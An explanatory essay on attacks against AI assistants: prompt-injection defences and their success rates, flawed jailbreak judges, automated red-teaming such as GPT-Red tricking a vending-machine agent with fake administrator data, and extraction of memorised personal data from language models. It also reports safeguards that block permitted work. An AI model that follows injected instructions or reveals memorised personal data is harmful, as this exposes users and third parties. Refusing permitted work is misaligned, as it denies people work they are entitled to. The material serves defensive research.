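The two defences together worked better than either did alone, but an attack still took little time. If we assume ten seconds per query for illustration, 77 queries take 13 minutes. The search rarely gained much after its first 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much time or effort that would take, so these numbers are a by-product and don't include the human effort of building the attacker.

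The competition provides some evidence that a defence can make attacks harder for human attackers. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an attacker would need almost 28 times as many attempts. With GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%). Each extra attempt gives the operator another chance to detect the attacker and close the account. Detection helps less against injections, because an attacker can test them on their own copy of a public assistant and send the victim only one that works.

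Some layers of defence fail together because they depend on the same model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine combinations of defences against more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker was a language model that adapted over hundreds of rounds to try to make a chatbot reveal secrets from its context. Every combination that relied on the chatbot's model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later.

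The exception was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the true leak rate for attacks of that kind is very probably below 0.02%. Such a filter suits secrets because the operator can list in advance what must not appear, which nobody can do for every harmful answer.

### Success rates that developers publish

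Developers now publish attack success rates for prompt injection in the system cards that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat summarises the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the card for Fable 5, which was tested against an adaptive attacker. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

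| Assistant | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
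| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's later benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's later benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The 63% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts is far below the 99% expected if attempts were independent, so here too the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. The task therefore matters as much to an operator as the model does. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, but attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts when the same model was operating a computer screen.

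The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is real progress on a static test. Anthropic says Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks in its competitions that worked on many models. The version for Fable 5.1 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Models that took part in the competitions usually do worse on it because competitors tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic reports only models that did not take part. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody had adapted the attacks to the reported models.

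The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Anthropic says Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, matched or improved on Fable 5 in each of its injection tests and did better on the Gray Swan benchmark than any earlier Claude model.

OpenAI's figures for October 2026 are similar. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, so 2.9% and 4.2% of attacks succeeded. On tests of whether the models follow the ranking of instructions, they scored 99.99% and 99.79%. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, in this work, but the report does not state how many attempts it had per goal. Both models also resisted jailbreaks over several turns better than GPT-5.6 Sol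 at every attack budget tested. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### The cost in blocked requests and lost usefulness

A classifier also blocks some harmless text, and when attacks are rare, most of what it blocks may be harmless. Suppose one web page in 100,000 contains an injection, roughly the frequency in the scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite, and a classifier blocks 1% of harmless pages. It will block about 1,000 harmless pages for every page that contains an injection.

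In the twelve-defence study, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, 72% with PromptGuard, 59% with Model Armor, and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PromptGuard reduced the fixed template's success rate only slightly, from 30% of scenarios to 26%. PIGuard stopped the template entirely and resisted the search best, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would last if PIGuard were adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

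Commercial safeguards are more selective, but users still notice them. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block can be no higher. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for a model with stronger hacking abilities.

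Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards to approved customers as Claude Mythos 5.1. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because tasks unrelated to cybersecurity triggered its cybersecurity safeguards. When that happens, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that fallback model. A safeguard against one kind of misuse can thus switch the conversation to a model that is easier to attack in another way.

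The model itself also refuses some permitted requests, though this is a smaller problem. In a test of Claude Code without the extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of sensitive but permitted ones, such as analysing the results of a security test.

### Designs that limit what an assistant can do

An assistant that cannot send email cannot forward the user's messages, whatever instructions an email contains. Some systems therefore limit the tools available for each task. For example, a tool filter selects the tools that the user's request needs and switches off the rest before the assistant reads any untrusted text. Summarising an inbox requires reading email but not sending it, so the attack from the start of this section fails even if it fools the model.

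"Plan-then-execute" designs go further. A model that sees only the user's request writes the whole plan, and ordinary code carries it out. In CaMeL, one such system, a second model without access to tools reads the untrusted text and returns only values, such as a date or an address, which the code puts into the plan. If u is the user's request and d and d′ are any two versions of the untrusted text, a strict design of this kind guarantees that

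tools(u, d) = tools(u, d′)

where tools(u, d) is the sequence of tools that the assistant uses. The attacker can change what is in the text but not which actions follow. The guarantee comes from the structure of the program, so it holds for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their experiments because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

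However, the equation does not cover the values passed to the tools. If the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's email, an attacker who controls that email can change the address, and the assistant will use the planned tool to send the report to the wrong person. An injection can also put a false statement into a summary that the user then believes.

Information-flow control addresses part of this gap. The system labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and ordinary code checks the labels before every action. A rule might forbid sending private data to any address that came from an untrusted email. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach to block indirect prompt injections deterministically, without relying on a model's judgement. The protection depends on the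 quality of the labels and rules, and a strict rule will also stop some emails that the user wanted to send.

These designs are less useful when the right next step depends on what the assistant reads. A user may want it to follow the instructions in a document or fix whatever a bug report describes, and no model can plan those steps before seeing the text. The loss is moderate on AgentDojo, where most tasks can be planned in advance. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

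Planning from the user's request also does nothing against a jailbreak, but the operator can still limit what each user's session can access. If a clinic's assistant can access only the logged-in patient's records, no prompt can make it open another patient's.

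## Which differences from image attacks matter

A computer can check whether an attack on an image classifier stayed within its norm ball and whether the label came out wrong. Attacks on chatbots usually allow neither check. Rando and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) build on this difference to argue that attacks on language models are harder than attacks on images to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of research may bring little progress. Their argument depends on claims about how to limit the attacker, how to count successes, how to search for strong attacks and whether guarantees are possible. Each claim faces a serious objection, and most of the claims fit jailbreaks better than prompt injections.

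### Limits on the attacker

The norm ball keeps an attacker close to the original image because the correct label depends on that image. Instructions for building explosives are an unacceptable output whatever the user wrote, so a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, and researchers almost always allow any input.

Rando and colleagues add that the attacker may alter the model. Someone who retrains a downloaded language model to stop refusing gets harmful answers, whereas retraining an image classifier until it gives wrong labels proves nothing. Without an agreed limit on what the attacker may do, two groups can attack the same chatbot under different rules and report success rates that nobody can compare.

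The objection is that real attackers on images don't keep their changes within a norm ball either. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody can see, and found none. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detection, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Spammers make images from scratch to carry their advertisements. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes less skill than computing a subtle pattern and works every time. A case that needs invisible changes may have turned up since 2018.

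Gilmer and colleagues also consider the norm a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel changes the values along a sharp edge between black and white by 255 steps, over thirty times the common bound of eight, yet few people would see a difference.

On this view, a chatbot user who may write anything is more like a real spammer than an attacker confined to a norm ball is. The norm-ball attacker belongs to a laboratory exercise and the other two to real security problems, a difference that has little to do with whether the input is an image or text. The exercise was still useful. Carlini and colleagues called the norm-ball model "highly limited" but argued that a classifier that fails within the ball will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers, who can make small changes as well as large ones.

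The same reasoning would justify testing chatbots against a restricted set of attacks. If a 20-token suffix makes a chatbot give a forbidden answer, the chatbot is not safe against people who can write anything. Researchers could use a test limited to such suffixes to find unsafe models, but not to show that a model is safe. Rando and colleagues mention fixed-length prefixes as a possible exercise and observe that the field has largely avoided such limits.

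The claim that a forbidden reply is forbidden for every input is also too broad. It holds for instructions for explosives but not for most prompt injections, where the right action depends on who made the request, much as the right label depends on the image.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Researchers can measure the success of an attack on an image classifier by counting wrong labels, but for an attack on a chatbot, someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe a case in which a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it. A judge who reads only the reply will record a success because it contains harmful text, even though the user has learned nothing.

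One remedy is to judge only what the reply adds to the input. OpenAI does roughly this for jailbreaks when it trains GPT-Red, its automated attacker. It rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. This works when the harm comes from the information itself. But an operator who fears that its support bot will print abuse does not care whether the user typed the insult first. If a third party plants the request to repeat, as in the payment description that could make a bank's assistant act against its customer, the repeated text may be a phishing message that the customer has never seen. Even with a more accurate judge, whether "please repeat this text" is an attack would depend on who wrote it, who reads the reply and what the developer wants to prevent.

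Automated attackers find this loophole on their own. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, the goal was to make the model print a fixed phrase. Their trained attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This raised its score but gave no evidence about the defence, so the researchers checked their reported attacks by hand.

Most jailbreak studies use a classifier or a general chat model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues list several faults in this practice. Many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the chatbot. And if a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, both miss the same harmful replies, so the defence looks almost perfect.

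Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured the errors. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. Together they determine how far a reported figure is from the truth:

measured attack success rate = true rate × recall / precision

A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 40% of attacks succeed and the chat models' precision is 0.9, the measured success rate would be 47% with the classifier and about 3% to 29% with the chat models. When Gao added harmless framing around unchanged harmful text, the chat models' verdicts reversed 57% to 100% of the time.

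*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst result for automated judges. It used human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automated judges did little better than chance. However, people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out plain refusals that are easy to classify. One of the four, the HarmBench judge, reached a precision of 0.91 in a human study for *AgenticRed* (2026), a project on automated jailbreaks. Both findings can be right if judges are accurate on clear cases but not on doubtful ones.

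Doubtful cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts, since researchers usually record a success if the judge flags any one reply. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and its errors are independent. An attack that never works would still have a 63% chance of being recorded as a success after 1,000 attempts, and would almost certainly be recorded as one after 10,000. Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request and tries again, can use 10,000 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they made the same mistakes on some requests. Collecting several flagged replies per request made the results more reliable.

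Many attacks need no judge of harm, which is the best objection to this part of the argument. A program can check whether an assistant sent an email or deleted a file, and Rando and colleagues accept that one can often measure the success of a prompt injection directly. Such programs also make mistakes. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the operator's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted that reply as a violation. A programmer can correct that rule but can't define harm exactly.

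Results are hard to compare over time for both kinds of attack. Developers update hosted models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

### People and algorithms as attackers

Simple programs attack image classifiers far better than people do. Nasr and colleagues note that this is unusual in computer security, where people devise most new attacks and programs excel only at simple searches, such as guessing passwords. Attacks on chatbots seemed to follow the usual pattern. In the twelve-defence study of 2025, people as a group did better than the automated search. Rando and colleagues still wrote in the 2026 version of their paper that the best attacks often come from human experts.

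Evidence from 2026 suggests, however, that automated attacks can outperform human ones at prompt injection. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models that were simultaneously learning to resist it, with about as much computing power as it uses for a production model's reinforcement learning. It then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

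The comparison probably exaggerates the gap in skill. GPT-Red could test drafts on the target and revise them, and it often received the target's token probabilities during training. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as people, and access alone improved its results considerably. OpenAI also compares average success rates, so the 13% seems to describe typical human attacks. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, counted a scenario as a human success if any participant succeeded.

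GPT-Red also worked outside the competition's scenarios. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by sending a message with false data that marked the message as an administrator's. It also got the agent to cancel another customer's order.

Other developers report similar progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that an automated system at Anthropic took 48 hours to beat human results in all but one of the tests, which included attacks on safety classifiers. The jailbreaking system in *AgenticRed* was developed against small open models and succeeded on every request in a standard test of GPT-5.1. That score comes from an automated judge, which has the weaknesses described above.

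People may still be better at inventing new kinds of attack. OpenAI cautions that they may find scenarios or methods that GPT-Red missed, and it gave GPT-Red less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image attacks. Automated attackers can also become repetitive. In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker trained against a single model often settled on one narrow type of attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injections left assistants easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Developers still pay human attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week contest with large prizes that several laboratories are sponsoring.

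A strong automated attacker also makes the problem easier to solve, because a developer can generate fresh attacks during training, as Mądry and colleagues did for images. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts in the competition's scenarios. A different attacker might do better, since GPT-5.6 had learned from this one. Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. Strong automated attacks also still cost more for dialogue systems than for images. A researcher can run projected gradient descent on a single graphics processor, but few outside the largest developers could afford to train another GPT-Red.

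### Guarantees when the input has no limit

A guarantee for an image classifier takes the form

f(x + d) = f(x) for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where f(x) is the label of image x. To prove it, one needs an exact description of what the attacker may do and of what counts as failure. Rando and colleagues argue that chatbots usually have neither, which leaves developers with training on known attacks, filters and other measures whose security nobody can calculate.

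But a guarantee can apply to the surrounding system instead of the model. In designs such as CaMeL, ordinary code limits the assistant's actions, so the guarantee doesn't depend on limiting the untrusted text. This approach also suits image classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues note that stop signs sometimes blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car needs controls that keep it safe when its classifier misses a sign, whether or not an attacker is involved.

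Rules in code fail where the reply itself does the harm. Code can check the recipient of an email but not whether an explanation would help someone build a weapon. Rando and colleagues are therefore largely right about guarantees against jailbreaks. They also warn that complicated, secret safeguards prevent outsiders from testing a system properly, which is a good reason to prefer rules in code, since a developer can publish them without weakening them.

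The table separates differences of principle, which would remain even with perfect judges and unlimited computing power, from those that better tools or practices could remove.

| Difference | Attacks on images | Attacks on chatbots and assistants | Principle or present tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the input | Norm ball around an original | Usually none | Principle: a jailbreak has no original to stay close to. Researchers could still agree on other limits |
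| Meaning of success | Wrong label | Harmful reply or unauthorised action | Principle for harmful replies; present tools for most actions |
| Scoring | A program compares labels | Automated judges make frequent errors | Present tools |
| Strongest attacker | Algorithms | People in 2025; in 2026, algorithms on some fixed tasks | Present tools |
| Guarantee | The label stays the same within the ball | The system takes only permitted actions | Principle for harmful replies; present tools for actions |
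| Repeating a test | The model stays fixed | Developers change hosted models unannounced | Present practice: developers could keep old versions available |

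## What it means for a model to memorise personal data

Attackers can also try to recover personal data from a dialogue system's training text. Henderson and colleagues imagined a home assistant that accidentally records its owner answering the phone and giving out a password. If the developer later trains a model on that recording, someone else may be able to extract the password by typing the words that came before it.

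To test this, the researchers hid ten secrets among 10,000 exchanges from the Ubuntu technical support conversations, so the secrets made up just under 0.1% of the data. Each secret was a pair of five-word phrases, a key and a value. They trained a simple reply-generating network on the mixture, entered the keys and counted how often the network replied with the right value. When the phrases were made of random identifiers that occur nowhere else, or of words from general English, the network's accuracy was close to 100%.

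Pairs made of words from the Ubuntu dialogues were harder to recover. A word such as "install" appears in many other messages, and their replies train the network towards an ordinary answer. A random identifier appears only in the secret, so no other example trains the network towards a different reply. This is a privacy risk because passwords, phone numbers and email addresses are also distinctive strings. However, the experiment was easier than a real attack because the network trained repeatedly on a small dataset and the researchers already knew the exact keys.

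### Discoverable and extractable memorisation

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define memorisation in two ways, which differ in what the attacker knows. Suppose the training data contains a passage made of a prefix p followed by a text x, and let Gen(q) be what the model writes after a prompt q. Then

x is discoverably memorised if Gen(p) = x

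x is extractably memorised if Gen(q) = x for some prompt q that an attacker without the training data can construct

Henderson and colleagues measured discoverable memorisation, because they supplied the true keys. An outsider who wants a stranger's password usually has to find a working prompt without knowing the original text.

Before 2023, the two measures gave very different results. Many language models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 tokens of true prefix. An attack on GPT-2 without true prefixes had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001%. Either realistic prompts extracted far less data, or the researchers could not tell how much they had extracted because they had to check GPT-2's outputs by hand with a search engine.

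Nasr and colleagues tested this on nine open models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output, and searched a sorted index of the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences, whereas the attack on GPT-2 had confirmed about 600. Most of the gap therefore came from the difficulty of checking whether output was memorised. A real attacker still faces that difficulty, and may extract a genuine phone number without knowing which of the many numbers in the output is genuine.

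The amount of memorised text extracted also depends on the number of queries. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, produced about 590,000 different memorised sequences in its first billion tokens of output and over 30 million in 500 billion tokens. An extraction experiment therefore gives a lower bound on what an attacker who made more queries could obtain. The 50-token rule prevents chance matches, but it lowers the count further because it excludes cases such as a phone number that the model reproduces without the surrounding text.

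A chatbot that draws its tokens at random may fail to reproduce a text on one attempt and succeed on the next. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the probability of at least one success in a given number of independent attempts. A test with one attempt per prompt would almost always miss a text with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, but the text has a 50% chance of appearing within 693 attempts and a 99% chance within 4,603.

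### Exposure of a planted secret

Researchers can detect memorisation even if the model never outputs the secret. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced a measure for this, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The researcher draws a secret at random from a known set of candidates, inserts it into the training data and trains the model. The researcher then ranks all the candidates by the probability that the trained model gives them, with the most probable at rank 1:

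exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9, so a secret number at rank 1 has the maximum exposure of 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits, and in the middle of the ranking it is 1 bit.

If the model has learned nothing about the secret, every rank is equally likely. The probability of reaching rank 1,000 or better by chance is 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. An exposure of 19.9 bits is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, even though the model assigns higher probability to 999 wrong numbers and would rarely generate the correct one.

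Exposure does not measure how easily an attacker could obtain the secret. A number at rank 1 might have a probability of 90% or one in 10,000, depending on how the model spreads its probability over the other candidates. The calculation also requires access to the model's probabilities and a secret drawn at random. Real phone numbers are not drawn at random, so a model may give a higher probability to numbers with a common area code without having memorised anyone's number.

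### Repetition and model size

Each occurrence of a passage in training raises its probability, so repetition should make memorisation more likely. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured this with real contact details. They used seven open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes emails from the energy company Enron. They compiled a list of 86,689 addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from those emails, ran 63 tests of 5,000 prompts each, and recorded which items on the list appeared in at least one test.

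| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phone numbers: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phone numbers: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

An address in an email signature can easily occur 50 times, because every quoted reply copies it. This is why developers remove duplicates from training data, but doing so doesn't eliminate the risk. The models reproduced three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred only once, and Henderson's network learned secrets that made up a tiny part of its data.

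Larger models also memorise more. Four of the models, from the Pythia family, were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differ only in size. The table gives the average number of real Enron addresses each model produced in a test of 5,000 prompts, each an email header with every field left blank.

| Pythia model, number of weights | Real addresses | Share of all addresses written |
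|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1 | 0.3% |
| 160 million | 6 | – |
| 410 million | 88 | – |
| 1.4 billion | 263 | 4.1% |

When the model grew about ninefold, from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights, the number of real addresses grew about fortyfold. A larger network can probably store more rare details without making its other predictions worse. The trend may not hold for current commercial models. They are far larger than any model in this test, but their developers also filter the training data and train the models to refuse some requests. Outsiders cannot repeat the count on these models because they do not have the training data to check against.

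A model's design also affects how much personal data it reproduces. Luo and colleagues compared standard language models with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. They trained one model of each type, both with 1.1 billion weights, on the same general text and then for one pass over the Enron emails. For each of 3,000 email addresses, they gave both models the 100 tokens that came before it. They then estimated how many addresses each model had at least an even chance of reproducing in 10,000 attempts. The estimate was 213 for the standard model and 16 for the diffusion model. This form of test suits the standard model, which learns by predicting what follows a given text.

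### Longer prompts and longer training

A longer prompt narrows down the passages that the model could be continuing. Suppose 200 training emails contain the words "call me on", each followed by a different number, and the model has learned them all equally well. Given only those three words, the model would produce any particular number at most once in 200 attempts on average. If the attacker adds a name and a company that appear together in only one of the emails, only that email's number fits the prompt.

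Experiments by Luo and colleagues give indirect evidence of how much additional correct text helps. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, reproduced 9 of the 3,000 addresses when it filled in all the blanks at once. It reproduced 179 when it filled in one token at a time, so that each correct token could help it predict the next.

A prompt's resemblance to the training data can matter as much as its length. When Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J the first twelve words of real Enron emails, it produced an average of 413 real addresses per test, only slightly more than the 374 it produced from blank headers. Blank headers probably work so well because they look like the start of an email. The emails' actual words helped more with phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180.

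Training for longer increases memorisation if the model goes over the same text again. Ten passes over an address that occurs five times expose the model to it about as much as one pass over an address that occurs 50 times. For this reason, Henderson and colleagues tracked their network's accuracy from one pass to the next. Training on new text doesn't repeat anyone's data, so it need not increase memorisation in the same way. LLaDA-8B had already trained on about 150 times as much text as the standard 1.1-billion-weight model when both made a single pass over the Enron emails. It still reproduced fewer addresses (179 against 213), but this is only weak evidence because the two models also differ in size and design.

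### Real addresses, inventions and guesses

A chatbot that writes a plausible email address may have memorised it, invented it, guessed it or found it on the web. Counting everything that looks like an address therefore exaggerates leakage. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, with phrases such as a request to send an email. It wrote an average of 1,632 different address-like strings per test, of which only 27 were on the Enron list. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were on it.

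The blank headers worked better. In an average test, GPT-J wrote 4,963 different addresses, of which 374, or 7.5%, were real Enron addresses. Some of the other 92.5% may belong to people whose addresses appear elsewhere in the Pile, so 374 is a minimum for real addresses. GPT-J ran without search tools, so it could not have found any of them through web search.

Some of the 374 may still be guesses. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that knows the pattern and some common names will occasionally write a real person's address without having memorised it. Makhlouf and colleagues count these as leaks because the model reveals the person's address either way. The difference matters for measuring memorisation, and the sharp rise with repetition suggests that guessing is not the main explanation. If it were, the model should have produced addresses that occurred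 only a few times more often, provided they followed the same pattern. The comparison is imperfect because people with common names may also have addresses that occur more often.

Phone numbers are harder to guess because they cannot be worked out from a name. If GPT-Neo had drawn its 939 numbers at random from the ten billion possible ten-digit strings, the expected number of matches would have been

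939 × 27,262 / 10,000,000,000 ≈ 0.003

instead of 15. Chance alone cannot explain the result, but partial memorisation could. Numbers in one office often share their first six digits, and a model that has learned those has only 10,000 endings to choose from.

Another way to separate memorisation from general skill is to test the model on similar text that it has never seen. Luo and colleagues did this with emails from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters. Their diffusion model was more likely to fill in blanked-out tokens correctly in the Enron emails it was trained on than in the unseen ones. But training on Enron emails would also make a model better at predicting Enron's style and topics, so held-out Enron emails would have made a fairer comparison.

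A model can also infer personal facts about someone who appears nowhere in its training data. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a comment that mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, the price of karak (a spiced tea) and coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games. From these details, a model can infer that the writer probably lives in Qatar and is about 30. This inference may invade the writer's privacy, but it is not evidence that the model memorised personal data.

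### Private phone numbers in chatbot replies

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that chatbots were giving out real people's phone numbers. Gizmodo (2026) reported that one of these people, a software developer in Israel, began to receive customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how people can use chatbots to find personal information (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). Gizmodo calls it an assumption that the numbers come from training data.

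A later case in Spain shows why the source is hard to establish. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that a 39-year-old engineer, identified only as Fernando, received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. One person wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another was looking for a used mountain bike, and others asked about a mango order and a car wash. Where Fernando could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian-speaking cook who wanted to contact a restaurant.

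Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) summarises the competing explanations for why the models produced the number. Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on business pages that ended up in the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, suggests that the models may have invented it, since they can produce some combinations of digits more often than others. Google also called it a possible hallucination, the usual term for something a model invents.

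The same number appeared for several businesses, which rules out a model that invents numbers uniformly at random. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which leaves well over 100 million possibilities, so such a model would almost never repeat one. The model may still have invented the number if it favours some numbers over others, as Hernández-Orallo describes. If a model strongly favours a few numbers, some of them will belong to real people, and only those people will notice.

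The model gave the same number for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant, which is evidence against the simplest form of memorisation. If it had memorised an old company listing, it should mostly give the number for that company or similar ones. The digits could still come from training data, such as a directory or an example in a web form, with the model inventing the link to each business. ChatGPT gave the same number, which suggests a shared source, but a single match could also occur because both models tend to generate similar digits.

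Web search is another possible source, because an assistant can copy a number from a page it has just read. According to Radar Digital, an ordinary search for Fernando's number found nothing, which makes a current web page a less likely source. However, the page may have been removed, or the number may appear on it in an unusual format.

Google could search its training data for the number. It could also switch off web search and ask Gemini for the phone numbers of many businesses that do not exist. If Fernando's number kept appearing but was not in the training data, the best explanation would be that Gemini was inventing it. The answer affects what Fernando can do. Petrini says he can use European data protection law to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number, but deleting it from the training data would not help if the models are inventing it.

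## Extracting training data from conversational models

The models that reproduced Enron addresses were base models, which have had no training in conversation and continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots rarely reproduce training text in response to ordinary messages. Experiments since 2023 suggest that chat training mostly changes how a model responds and removes little of what it has memorised.

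### Why a chatbot looks safer than its base model

An attacker can give a base model the first half of a memorised email and let it write the rest. A chatbot's template puts the attacker's text inside the user's turn and then starts a new turn for the model, so the model responds to the half-finished email instead of completing it. The model may also evade a request to continue the text. Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a passage about the BBC that stopped just before the number of staff. ChatGPT replied that the user had not given complete information, although the researchers later showed that it had memorised the passage.

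They then ran a larger test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to programmers, asking it thousands of times to repeat a few random tokens and continue writing. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, 0.02% belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the web. The figure was 0.031% for OPT with 1.3 billion weights, a much smaller base model, and 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model that isn't conversational. Taken alone, these results would suggest that alignment training had almost solved the problem.

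### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

Researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word over and over. It did so at first, but after up to a few hundred repetitions it often began writing unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. Copied text made up roughly 3% of tokens, 150 times the rate under ordinary prompting. With $200 worth of queries, the researchers collected over 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, code, website terms and a real person's email signature.

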